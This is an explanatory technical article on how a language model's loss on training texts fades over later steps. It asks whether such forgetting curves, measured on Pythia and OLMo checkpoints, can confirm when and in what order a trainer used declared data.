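# Forgetting curves of memorized examples as evidence of when training data was used

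## Checkpoints, training order and the loss on a single example

A language model predicts a text somewhat better just after training on it than before. Part of this improvement fades as the model trains on other texts. A forgetting curve plots the remaining improvement against the number of training steps since the model last trained on the text. Because the curve falls with time, researchers have tried to infer when a model trained on a text from how well it predicts that text.

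The inference matters most where one party has to take another's word about training data. Suppose a company (the trainer) gives an outside party (the verifier) two copies of a model saved at different points in training, along with a list of the data it says it used between them. The trainer recorded a fingerprint of each copy at the time, so neither can be a later substitute. Can the verifier confirm the list from the weights alone? The trainer may have left out data it used, such as pirated books or benchmark questions, added data it never used, or given the wrong order.

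Whether forgetting can show when a model was trained on a text depends on how strongly the text affects the model and how quickly that effect fades. Researchers can measure this properly only on models whose training data and order are public. Much of this work has used Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, a family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

### What happens in a training step

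A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine those probabilities. The loss on a text is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, so a lower loss means that the model predicted the text better. A model that gave each of those tokens a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08, while a model that gave each one in four would have a loss of about 1.39.

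Training lowers the loss by many small corrections, known as gradient steps. At each step the training program takes a batch, i.e. a fixed number of texts, and changes the weights by a rule that Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, write as

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

Here θ stands for the weights, Bₜ for the batch at step t, and ∇L for the gradient, the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest. The learning rate η sets how far the weights move in the opposite direction. Real runs refine this rule (Pythia used Adam, an optimizer that also keeps running averages of past gradients), but working out when a batch was used is already conceivable under the simple version, because the batch acts on the weights directly at one step and every later step responds to other batches.

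The learning rate usually climbs from near zero during a warm-up, peaks and then declines. *OLMo* (2024), the paper that introduced the OLMo family, reports a warm-up of 5,000 steps and a peak of 0.0003 for the first 7-billion-parameter model. The Pythia models end at a tenth of their peak rate, according to *Pythia-70M*, EleutherAI's documentation page for the smallest model. Other things being equal, the same text therefore changes the weights less at the end of a run than near the peak.

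An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Large models often train for about one epoch or less, so most texts are used once and have a single training date. In a two-epoch run, each text has two dates.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one training step, and a segment is the ordered data between two consecutive checkpoints. A verifier also needs a validation set of texts that the model never trained on, drawn from the same source as the training data. During training, the loss falls on nearly all text, seen or unseen, because the model is getting better at language in general. The verifier can separate this general improvement from the effect of training on a particular text only by comparing the loss on that text with the loss on unseen text.

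### What a hash fixes and what it leaves open

The fingerprint in the opening example is a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. A trainer who deposits the hash of a checkpoint with a third party on a given day has therefore committed to that file without revealing it. If the trainer hands over the checkpoint a year later, the verifier recomputes the hash and compares it with the deposited one.

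A trainer can commit to data in the same way. EleutherAI's project instructions, copied in the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, give the SHA-256 hash of the deduplicated Pythia training data file. The hash's stated purpose is to detect a damaged download. But the file contains text that is already tokenized, and EleutherAI recommends using it instead of preparing the data again because it preserves the order in which the models saw the data.

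A hash commitment proves that a file existed by a certain date and has not changed since, but it does not show how the file was made. A trainer can therefore commit to two genuine checkpoints and a false data list. The timing of the commitment also matters. Ai2 offers extra early checkpoints for its 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, one every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps. According to Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints*, the team produced them after the original run. They are still suitable for studying early training, but a verifier would need further proof that they match the original run before accepting them as a record of it.

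### Three meanings of memorization

Researchers use the word "memorization" for at least three different things, and the differences decide what can serve as a date.

Memorization, in its oldest everyday sense, means that a model given the opening of a training text continues it word for word. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, took the first 64 tokens of every training sequence, supplied 32 of them, and counted the sequence as memorized if the model produced the other 32 exactly. They then tested whether the memorized sequences cluster at some point in the training order. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the number of memorized sequences per batch closely fitted a Poisson distribution, as expected of events that occur at random at a constant rate. A sequence that the finished model can reproduce is therefore about as likely to come from the beginning of training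 as from the end.

Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, ran the same kind of test on 112 checkpoints of OLMo 7B, spaced 5,000 steps apart, using about 1.2 million sequences. The final model reproduced 26,423 of them, or 2.19%. Only 1,127 were reproduced at every checkpoint after the untrained one. Others were forgotten and then reproduced again, often many times. Leybzon and Kervadec see their results as contradicting the constant rate in Pythia, but the two studies do not count quite the same thing. Biderman and colleagues grouped sequences by their place in the training data, while Leybzon and Kervadec grouped them by the checkpoint that could reproduce them.

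One of their results complicates dating a text this way. Half of the sequences that the final model could recite had already appeared correctly in its output within the first 6% of training, when a shuffled run would have covered only a small part of the texts. Many of these early successes probably come from near copies elsewhere in the data, or from stock phrases that a model can complete without having seen that document.

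In a second sense, a model has memorized a text if its loss on that text is lower than its loss on comparable text it never saw. The memorization score measures this at one checkpoint as the mean validation loss minus the loss on the example. Unlike recitation, the score can be computed for every text at every checkpoint, and it varies by degree. But it also depends on how easy the text is to predict, so a standard legal notice will score high even in a model that never trained on it.

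In the third, causal meaning, memorization is how much training on a text changed the model's loss on it, compared with the same run without that text. This is the quantity a verifier wants, but nobody can observe it directly because the run without the text never took place. Lesci and colleagues estimate it by following trained and untrained texts over time. They do this for groups of texts that share a training step, because the estimate for a single text is too uncertain.

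Invented numbers show how much the meanings can differ. Suppose the validation loss is 2.5 at two neighbouring checkpoints. A legal notice has a loss of 1.2 at both, so its score is 1.3 at both. The model may well be able to recite the notice, but the score did not change between the checkpoints. A difficult poem has a loss of 2.9 at the first checkpoint and 2.6 at the second, so its score rises from −0.4 to −0.1. That is still below the score of the average unseen text, and the model cannot recite any of the poem. But the poem's loss fell by 0.3 while the validation loss stayed the same, as one would expect if the poem was in the segment of training data between the checkpoints. For this reason, dating relies mostly on the comparative and causal senses. The simplest link between them is the memorization delta, which is the change in the score from one checkpoint to the next.

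### Pythia

Biderman and colleagues built the Pythia models to study questions about training order. The main suite has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with two versions of each. One version was trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. Within a version, all eight sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, so researchers can check whether a pattern found at one size also appears at another on the same batches.

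Each batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and each run lasts 143,000 steps, about 300 billion tokens in all. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints per model: the untrained state, ten from the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps. A segment between two consecutive 1,000-step checkpoints therefore contains 1,024,000 sequences. A script reconstructs the training data in its original order, so researchers can look up the step at which any sequence was used and check an estimate against it.

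The original Pile has 334 billion tokens, more than the models were trained on, so runs on it end before completing one epoch and leave some of the data unused. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, and runs on it cover the data about one and a half times. Dividing its size by the number of tokens per step puts the start of the second pass near step 98,700, and nearly half of the data is used twice.

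EleutherAI trained additional models that are useful as controls. For five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters, there are nine further copies with other random seeds. At 160 million parameters, there are also variants with separate seeds for the data order and the initial weights, so a researcher can change one and hold the other fixed. In the superseded first release of the suite, some checkpoint labels differ from the actual training step. Three sizes in that release used batches twice as large, and EleutherAI renamed their checkpoints to match the rest by tokens seen, so the file labelled step 1,000 for the old 1.4-billion-parameter model comes from step 500.

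The Pythia models are small and old by the standards of the field. They were also trained in a single stage, whereas developers now commonly train in several, with different data in each. The OLMo family is closer to current practice.

### OLMo, from 2024 to Olmicro

The first OLMo models, released in February 2024, have 1 and 7 billion parameters and were trained on 2 and 2.46 trillion tokens respectively. Each batch held about 4 million tokens, so a thousand steps of OLMo cover roughly twice as much text as a thousand steps of Pythia. The training order is available to researchers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used it for the first OLMo, the revised version 1.7 and OLMo 2.

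Ai2 trained OLMo 2 in two stages, a long one on mostly web text and a short one on selected, higher-quality data, and provides checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps. For the final weights of the 7-billion-parameter model, it ran the second stage three times on the same 50 billion tokens, each time in a different order, and averaged the results, so a question about the order of data in that stage has three correct answers. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* describes this procedure and a larger variant used for the bigger models.

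Ai2's *Olmo 3* followed on 20 November 2025, with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and three stages of base training. The step count restarts in each stage, so a date has to include both the stage and the step. The Olmo 3 checkpoints used in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) reach step 1,413,814 in the first stage, 47,600 in the second and 11,921 in the third. The data, code and configurations are open. In September 2026, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues reported in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* that they had repeated the first two stages of the 7-billion-parameter model on Google's own chips and matched the original on held-out tests. This is good evidence that the published recipe is complete, but it doesn't show that the weights agree or that the batches came in the stated order, since a model trained on the same data in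 a different order could perform just as well on such tests.

The newest release is Olmicro, which Ai2 published on 30 November 2026 as a successor to Pythia for researchers with little computing power. *Introducing Olmicro* lists five model sizes, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, except in the final stage of the four smaller models, where they are 5,000 steps apart. The first training stage ranges from 423 billion tokens for the smallest model to 5.07 trillion for the largest, and two further stages add 100 billion tokens each.

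Park (2026), in *Olmicro*, a Korean summary of the technical report, adds two details relevant to dating when data was used. The release includes training states with the optimizer's running averages, which are necessary to resume a run exactly. The learning rate also falls to zero at the end of every stage, and the next stage loads only the weights and starts with a fresh optimizer. Ai2 has released the training data and code, but its announcement does not mention a tool like Pythia's for reading out each batch. Until someone rebuilds the training order from the code, Olmicro is better suited to studying groups of data, e.g. comparing stages, than individual batches.

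### What a timestamp needs

A text's loss can show when a model trained on it only if that training changes the loss noticeably and the change fades regularly enough to tell recent data from old.

A verifier with two checkpoints relies on training leaving a visible trace in the loss. If the loss on texts in the declared segment falls more between the first checkpoint and the second than the loss on unseen text does, this supports the declaration. Regular fading of the trace matters more to someone who has only a late checkpoint and wants to know how long ago the model saw a text. If the trace vanished at once, everything but the latest batches would look unseen, and if it never faded, the first batch would look like the last.

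Kuditipudi and colleagues summarize earlier tracking studies as finding that the likelihood of a sequence typically rises sharply after the first exposure and then drifts back toward the mean. They also took training examples of the deduplicated Pythia 6.9B and plotted the model's loss on each against its place in the training order. The points scatter widely, and a trend is visible only over many examples. The other Pythia 6.9B, which trained in an unrelated order, shows almost no trend on the same examples, so the pattern does not come from the texts themselves.

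Averaging explains much of why a large set of texts is easier to date than a single text. If the losses of single texts vary independently with standard deviation σ, their mean over n texts has a standard deviation of only σ/√n. Averaging over all 1,024,000 sequences between two regular Pythia checkpoints therefore reduces the noise by a factor of about 1,000. A shift in loss far too small to notice in one document can be clear in the average for the whole segment, even though the date of the single document remains uncertain.

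## Measuring the loss drop caused by training on a batch

Training on a batch lowers the loss on its texts, but part of that drop comes from general improvement, which also lowers the loss on unseen texts. To isolate the rest, researchers estimate what the loss on those same texts would have been if the model had never trained on the batch.

### Why a step lowers the loss on its own batch

For a small change in the weights, the loss changes by approximately the dot product of the gradient and that change: multiply the two numbers for each weight, then add up the results. The plain training rule changes the weights by −η∇L(B), where η is the learning rate and ∇L(B) is the gradient on the batch B. The loss on the batch therefore changes by about

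ΔL(B) ≈ −η ∇L(B) · ∇L(B) = −η ‖∇L(B)‖²

The squared length of the gradient is positive unless the gradient is zero, so the loss falls, to a first-order approximation. The approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the learning rate, so a step that is too large can overshoot and raise the loss.

The same step changes the loss on any other text x by about −η∇L(x) · ∇L(B). If the two gradients point in similar directions, the loss on x falls, even though the model has not trained on x. The loss stays about the same if the gradients are perpendicular and rises if they point in opposite directions.

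Roberts (2021), in *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error*, averaged these changes over random batches from one source of data:

- unseen texts: −η‖G‖²
- texts in the batch: −η‖G‖² − η tr(Σ)/N

G is the average gradient over all texts from the source, N is the number of texts in the batch, and tr(Σ) measures how much the gradients of individual texts vary around that average. The loss drops by η‖G‖² on both seen and unseen texts, and by an additional η tr(Σ)/N on texts in the batch. This additional drop is proportional to the learning rate η, and doubling the batch size halves it because each text then has half as much weight in the update.

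Adam, the optimizer used for Pythia, scales the step separately for each weight. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) gives the same approximations with a scaling factor for each weight. Since Adam's factors are positive, a batch's gradient still pushes that batch's loss down. But Adam also carries over some of the direction of earlier batches, which can make the loss drop larger or smaller on any given step.

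Researchers can measure how much a text benefits from its own update. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) splits the change in a text's loss exactly for one step of AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Each contribution is the product of how sensitive the text's loss is to the weights, how far the update moves them, and how well the update's direction agrees with the text's gradient. Agreement ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value lowers the loss.

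They applied this to Pythia checkpoints by inserting texts into a simulated batch, with 32 texts in each of four classes. Through most of later training, the agreement between a text and its own update in the 1-billion-parameter model was about 0.18 for texts that the finished model could not recite. It was about 0.25 for recitable texts with at most five copies in the data and 0.3 to 0.4 for those with more. Average agreement with updates from other data stayed near zero, except for the heavily copied texts, where it turned negative. The simulation leaves out Adam's carry-over from earlier batches because EleutherAI did not release the optimizer states.

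### Why the raw drop misleads

Agreements near zero on individual steps can still add up over many steps. Between two regular Pythia checkpoints, a typical text is in the batch for one step, and the other 999 steps use different texts. Each of those steps may slightly improve the model's general ability to predict English, and together they can lower the loss on the text by more than its own step does.

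An experiment on OLMo 2 shows how large this effect can be. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the official second stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter model, which uses 50 billion tokens, but replaced about 0.2% of the training chunks with their own documents. Ai2's original run used the same data in the same order everywhere else, so it served as the comparison. The researchers matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random.

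Researchers took 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, inserted one document from each pair into the training data once, and held out the other. Training on a document raised its average log-probability per token by 0.0221 more than its partner's. For arXiv papers alone, the difference was 0.0232. But held-out arXiv papers also gained 0.0421 per token over the original run, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. Someone who looked only at the raw gain would therefore have attributed more memorization to an unused paper than training on a paper causes.

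Papers from the same source have similar gradients, so by the first-order formula, a training step on one also lowers the loss on the others. Comparing with unseen text corrects for this shared drop only if that text resembles the texts being tested.

### The counterfactual and two ways to estimate it

Lesci and colleagues use the causal sense of memorization, so they have to estimate the loss that a text would have had at the same checkpoint if the model had not trained on it.

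An older approach trains many models, some with the text and some without, and compares the two groups' averages. It can estimate the effect for a single text, but it takes a lot of compute. It also measures how strongly models of a given design tend to memorize the text, whereas a verifier wants to know what happened in one particular run. Lesci and colleagues instead use checkpoints from that run to estimate the average effect for a group of texts trained on at the same time.

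Their simpler method, the difference estimator, subtracts the group's mean loss from the mean validation loss at one checkpoint c:

validation loss at c − group loss at c

This is the average memorization score of the group. It equals the causal effect on average if the group and the validation set are random samples from the same source. That condition does not quite hold for the deduplicated Pythia models, because the usual comparison texts come from the validation set of the original Pile. If those texts are slightly easier or harder to predict than the group's, the estimate of memorization will be too low or too high.

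The difference-in-differences estimator, a standard tool in economics, also uses a checkpoint b from before the model trained on the group:

(group loss at b − group loss at c) − (validation loss at b − validation loss at c)

The first bracket is the raw drop in loss. The second estimates how far the loss would have fallen without training on the batch. A constant difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out because it affects each set's loss equally at both checkpoints.

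One of the method's two assumptions is parallel trends, which means that without training on the group, its mean loss would have changed by the same amount as the validation loss. This is weaker than requiring the two sets to be equally difficult. It is plausible in a well-shuffled run, since each batch is close to a random sample of the data. It can fail if the group contains mostly scientific papers and the validation set mostly web pages, or if hard texts improve at a different rate from easy ones.

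No anticipation means that training on the group has no effect before it happens. This almost certainly holds in a single pass with a correct record of the data order, because a training step cannot change earlier weights. It becomes doubtful when the record is wrong, because the model may have already trained on the texts before checkpoint b. Part of their effect would then be in the starting loss, and the estimator would miss it.

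The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation:

| | Loss before | Loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 2.520 | 2.495 | −0.025 |
| Validation set | 2.500 | 2.490 | −0.010 |
| Batch, estimated without training on it | 2.520 | 2.510 | −0.010 |

The loss on the batch falls by 0.025, but the validation loss falls by 0.010 over the same period. The difference of 0.015 is the batch's memorization delta, which estimates the effect of training on the batch.

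The difference estimator would give 2.490 − 2.495 = −0.005 here, as though training had made the batch harder to predict. The batch was harder than the validation set from the start, which cannot be seen from a single checkpoint. An effect of 0.015 is small for one token, raising the typical probability of the correct token by about 1.5%. Lesci and colleagues measure performance by the total log-probability over a whole sequence, and over 2,048 tokens the effect adds up to about 31 units.

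### What the Pythia runs show

Lesci and colleagues applied the difference-in-differences estimator to deduplicated Pythia models with 70M, 160M, 410M, 1.4B, 6.9B and 12B parameters. They left out the 2.8B model because its checkpoints did not seem to match the recorded data order. Kuditipudi and colleagues later found strong evidence that this model, although labelled as deduplicated, had trained on the original Pile. If the label were correct, a match as strong as the one they found would have a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

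Evaluating every training sequence at every checkpoint would have taken too much compute, so Lesci and colleagues randomly chose ten batches from each 1,000-step segment and ten sequences from each batch, about 14,300 training sequences in total. They added 2,000 validation sequences and evaluated the models at 96 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 95,000. The main analysis stops there because the models begin to repeat the data after that step.

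The researchers had only one checkpoint per 1,000 steps, so they treated the whole segment as if the model had trained on it at one moment. But on average, the model trained on a sequence in the segment about 500 steps before the next checkpoint. The "instantaneous memorization" they report has therefore had some time to fade, and the effect immediately after the training step is probably larger.

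This immediate effect was present in every segment. It was stronger in larger models and stronger early in training than late, broadly following the rise and fall of the learning rate. The formula from Roberts predicts such a link, since the batch-specific part of the drop is proportional to the learning rate. The effect need not follow the learning rate exactly, because the scatter of the gradients also changes as the model learns.

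Lesci and colleagues then measured the effect at later checkpoints. It lasted longer in larger models, and the 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting effect. Averaged over segments, the effect levelled off about 25,000 steps after training on the batch. This does not establish the exact shape of the decline, because several curves can look similar over such a range.

By step 95,000, the end of the first pass, the effect was no longer statistically significant for many segments, and it was strongest for the most recent ones. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate also contributes to this pattern, because a high rate makes new data leave a strong trace but quickly overwrite older traces, while a low rate slows both processes. The learning rate had fallen to about a third of its peak by then. The Pythia runs alone are not enough to determine how much of the pattern the learning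 rate explains, because the later segments were both trained on at a lower rate and followed by less training that could make their effects fade.

The pattern was similar across model sizes. Lesci and colleagues correlated the full set of estimates for each pair of models and found that estimates from the 410-million-parameter model predicted those from the 12-billion-parameter model well. Estimates from the two smallest models predicted them less well, possibly because those models' training was unstable.

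This regularity does not extend to individual texts. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth et al., 2023) checked which sequences each Pythia model could recite. The 70-million-parameter model recited only 19.7% of the sequences that the 12-billion-parameter model could, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model recited 79.5%. Recitation is a different measure, but the contrast suggests that a small model can help calibrate a test for a large group of data in a bigger model, but is little help with any particular document.

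### The dispute over training order

In the original Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues expected a model to memorize later data more, on the theory that it has had less time to absorb that data into its general knowledge. But they found that the sequences a model could recite were spread evenly over the training order, and concluded that developers could not reduce memorization by moving sensitive texts to the beginning or end of training. Lesci and colleagues instead advise developers who must use such texts to use them early, when the model has the most time left to forget them.

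Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different measures and statistical methods. The illustrative effect of 0.015 per token shows how the measures can give different results. Over the 32 tokens that the model has to recite, it multiplies the probability of the correct continuation by about 1.6. For an ordinary text with a loss of 2.5 per token, that probability is around 10⁻³⁵, so the model will almost certainly still fail to recite it. Only a text already close to the threshold for recitation would cross it.

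Their own comparison of measures supports this explanation. When they replaced log-probability with the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, most of the immediate effect in the 410-million-parameter model disappeared. Recitation is stricter still, since all 32 tokens must be correct. It is also sensitive to small differences in computation. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10 to 20% of the sequences that earlier work had listed as recitable, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

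Biderman and colleagues checked the counts against a Poisson distribution, which is a weak test for a gradual trend. Suppose the average count rose steadily from 9 per batch at the start of training to 11 at the end. The variance of the counts would be only about 3% higher than under a constant rate of 10, so the Poisson fit would still look excellent. But comparing the first and second halves of the run, each with 143,000 batches of 512 sequences, would show a difference in average count more than 80 times its standard error.

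Other evidence also suggests that training order affects the loss. The trend that Kuditipudi and colleagues plotted for one Pythia model also appears in OLMo models. The correlations were small, mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, but clear over up to a million sequences. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied a separate set of small models and found that examples seen later in training tended to be easier to identify as training data, although example length complicated the pattern.

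Biderman, the lead author of the Pythia paper, has since accepted this conclusion. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe the 2023 result as an initial null finding and say that better methods confirmed the original hypothesis. The new evidence mainly concerns the probabilities a model assigns, so it does not show that the count of sequences the model could recite was wrong. For estimating when data was used in training, the probabilities are more useful because they respond to changes far too small to alter what the model recites.

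### How many texts an estimate needs

The loss on a single text varies between checkpoints for many reasons. Training on a few batches about a related subject may lower it, and an unrelated change to the weights may raise it. These fluctuations can easily be larger than the effect of training on the text once.

Lesci and colleagues derive how this noise affects their estimate. Let σ be the standard deviation of the loss across texts, and ρ the correlation between a text's loss at the two checkpoints. The change in one text's loss then has variance

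s² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

If the texts vary independently and σ and ρ are the same in both sets, the difference-in-differences estimate has variance s²/n + s²/m, where n is the number of texts in the group and m is the number in the validation set. The correlation ρ is normally high, because a difficult text remains difficult. If ρ exceeds 0.5, comparing changes in loss gives a more precise estimate than comparing losses at one checkpoint.

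The standard sample-size formula follows from this. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect δ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, using equally many training and validation texts, a researcher needs in each set about

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/δ² ≈ 15.7 × s²/δ²

Suppose, again for illustration, that σ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.995. The noise in the change in a single text's loss, s, is then 0.05, more than three times the effect of 0.015 in the worked example.

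| Comparison | Noise per text | Effect | Texts needed in each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change between checkpoints | 0.05 | 0.015 | 175 |
| Change between checkpoints | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1,570 |
| Level at one checkpoint | 0.50 | 0.015 | 17,400 |

The required number of texts is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect one-third as large requires nine times as many texts. Using the earlier checkpoint reduces the required number a hundredfold in this example. A single text is still almost useless because, if the noise is normally distributed, about 38% of unseen texts would show an extra drop of 0.015 or more by chance.

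Under the same assumptions, one estimate in the Pythia study, based on 100 training sequences from a segment and 2,000 validation sequences, has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.014. But the study includes 4,560 such estimates, one for each combination of a segment and a later checkpoint. At the 5% level, about 228 would look significant by chance. Lesci and colleagues therefore use a method that widens the margins of error to cover all the estimates together. The crudest correction of this kind would raise the detectable effect to about 0.027. So an insignificant estimate at the end of the first pass may reflect a small remaining effect rather than complete forgetting.

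Measurements confirm that training is easier to detect from many texts than from one. Banaei and colleagues tried to identify which documents they had inserted into OLMo 2's training data, using the original run as an almost perfect counterfactual. Given one inserted and one unused document, their main score was higher for the inserted one 76.7% of the time. But a single threshold that flagged only 1% of unused documents caught just 3.8% of the inserted ones. When they combined results across pairs of documents, 13 pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the training at the 5% significance level.

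A verifier would not have that counterfactual run. The best substitute in the experiment was another official run of the same stage with the data in a different order. With this run as the reference, the test needed 14 pairs. A verifier with only the trainer's checkpoints would have to use an earlier checkpoint as the reference. With the one from just before the second stage, the test needed 87 pairs. That checkpoint is almost 24,000 steps before the final model, so a verifier with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart may need fewer pairs.

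Hayes and colleagues found a similar limit for single examples even with far more computation. They trained over 4,000 models with up to 1 billion parameters and compared each example's loss under the target model with its loss under 128 others, some trained on the example and some not. For models trained on their data once, this method ranked a training example above an unseen one about 55% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

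Adding more texts reduces random error, but not the bias that arises if the validation set follows a different trend from the training texts. In the OLMo 2 experiment, unused arXiv papers gained 0.0421 per token, so comparing inserted papers with unseen texts from a source that gained nothing would have added an error nearly twice the size of the true effect. With a million sequences, that error would look highly statistically significant.

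## How the drop fades over later training steps

In most measurements, the extra drop in loss after a model trains on a batch fades quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Results differ on whether the drop eventually disappears or levels off above zero. This matters a lot for old data, because two curves that look alike over the first thousand steps can imply dates tens of thousands of steps apart.

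### The first fifty steps

The loss on a batch reaches its lowest point some time after the step that uses the batch, because the running average of gradients in Adam and AdamW carries each batch into later updates. In OLMo's settings, the average keeps nine-tenths of its previous value at every step, so after 50 steps a batch's gradient has only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of its original weight. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, therefore count time from the best prediction within 50 steps of the update. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, inserted whole batches into the training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and found the lowest loss about 25 steps after each one.

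With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the delay before a batch's effect peaks hardly changes an average over a whole segment. It matters only for the last few dozen batches before a checkpoint, because the trainer saves the weights before their effect peaks.

### Early measurements and the forgetting baseline

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, studied models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. For the forgetting experiments, they trained for many epochs on WikiText-103, which contains about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. At one checkpoint they trained once on a "special batch" containing the entire validation set, then returned to the ordinary training data. They tracked the share of tokens in the special batch for which the model's top prediction was correct.

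This share fell by roughly one percentage point per epoch over the first three epochs, and by a tenth of a point or less per epoch at the end. Tirumala and colleagues called its lowest value the forgetting baseline. The baseline rose steadily with model size but hardly depended on when the batch was inserted. In the smallest model, inserting it at the 14th, 39th or 63rd epoch changed the baseline by only about a thousandth.

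This baseline is not necessarily a permanent trace of training, for two reasons. First, the measure includes tokens the model would have predicted correctly without training on the special batch. A larger model gets more tokens right in text it has never seen, so its baseline would be higher even if it had forgotten the special batch completely. Second, the loss on the special batch often kept rising after the share of correct tokens had levelled off. Tirumala and colleagues note this and add that the baseline would not have been visible from the loss alone. A verifier who dates data by its loss therefore cannot assume that the baseline applies.

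In newer work on Pythia, Eichin and colleagues also find that larger models forget less, but their results contradict the 2022 study's finding that larger models memorize faster.

Jagielski and colleagues also measured forgetting in 2022 as a privacy question, since an attacker can extract less from a model that has forgotten a person's data. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) cites that work for the finding that further training can erase examples memorized early on.

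### Invented facts in OLMo

Chang and colleagues tracked the decline step by step. They resumed training OLMo 1B and 7B from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, restoring the optimizer state, and inserted 120 descriptions of fictional things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Forty descriptions appeared ten times in the same wording, 100 steps apart. Another 40 appeared ten times in different wordings, and the other 40 appeared once. After 1,000 steps, ordinary training continued for another 1,500.

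The researchers measured the log-probability of a short phrase that completes a sentence. Some test sentences came word for word from the description, some were paraphrases, and some required combining several of its statements. The share of the gain left t steps after the last peak is

R(t) = (log-probability at t − log-probability before the first exposure) / (log-probability at the peak − log-probability before the first exposure)

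This compares the model with its earlier state, not with unseen text, so any general improvement counts as retention. That improvement is probably small over 2,500 steps in the middle or late part of a run.

R(t) fell along a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of t. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but a power law is straight only when both axes are logarithmic. Their fit has the form

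R(t) ≈ a · log₁₀(T/t)

where a is the share of the gain lost with each tenfold increase in steps, and T is the age at which nothing is left. For the 7-billion-parameter model at the middle checkpoint, with identical repeats and word-for-word tests, a was 0.25 and T was about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. The fitted line leaves about 60% of the gain after 100 steps and 35% after 1,000. At the late checkpoint, a was 0.20 and T was about 93,000 steps.

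The slopes are based on measurements, but the values of T are extrapolations, because the experiment ended 1,500 steps after the last insertion. The figure of 25,000 steps is about 17 times as long. It happens to match the point where the average effect in Pythia levelled off, but levelling off does not mean that the effect reached zero.

In the 7B model, identical repeats produced a larger gain than paraphrases, but that gain also faded faster. The slopes at the three checkpoints were 0.26, 0.25 and 0.20 for identical text, and 0.20, 0.21 and 0.18 for paraphrases. By the end of the measurements, the two groups had similar gains. The difference in fading speed is less reliable in the 1B model, where the gain from paraphrases faded slightly faster at the middle checkpoint. Chang and colleagues give no slopes for descriptions used only once, which would be the closest match to ordinary text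 in a one-epoch run.

They also continued training with batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048. At the middle checkpoint, the extrapolated point of complete forgetting dropped from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, a factor of 37. But each small batch has one-sixteenth as many tokens, so the drop in steps was only from about 25,000 to 10,700, a factor of 2.3. At the early checkpoint, the number of steps rose from about 24,000 to 33,000. Forgetting curves from runs with different batch sizes can therefore look very different or quite similar, depending on whether the horizontal axis shows tokens or steps.

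### Whole batches and timed insertions

An experiment with entire batches is closer to what a verifier needs because it uses ordinary text and a single exposure. *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024), which introduced AdEMAMix as an alternative to AdamW, measured the loss on a held-out batch before and after training on it at different points in a run. The loss climbed back faster under AdamW than under AdEMAMix. With both optimizers, the model retained a batch better when it trained on it later in the run.

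Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated this experiment with AdamW in their OLMo 2 run, which lasted 100,000 steps. They replaced nine batches, one every 10,000 steps, with other text from the same distribution. Ai2's original 1B model never trained on the replacement text and had the same learning-rate schedule up to step 90,000, so its loss serves as a baseline. In the three cases they plot over the long run, the loss on the inserted batch dropped sharply and then returned to the original model's level. The return was faster than in the AdEMAMix experiment. They did not fit a formula to the curves.

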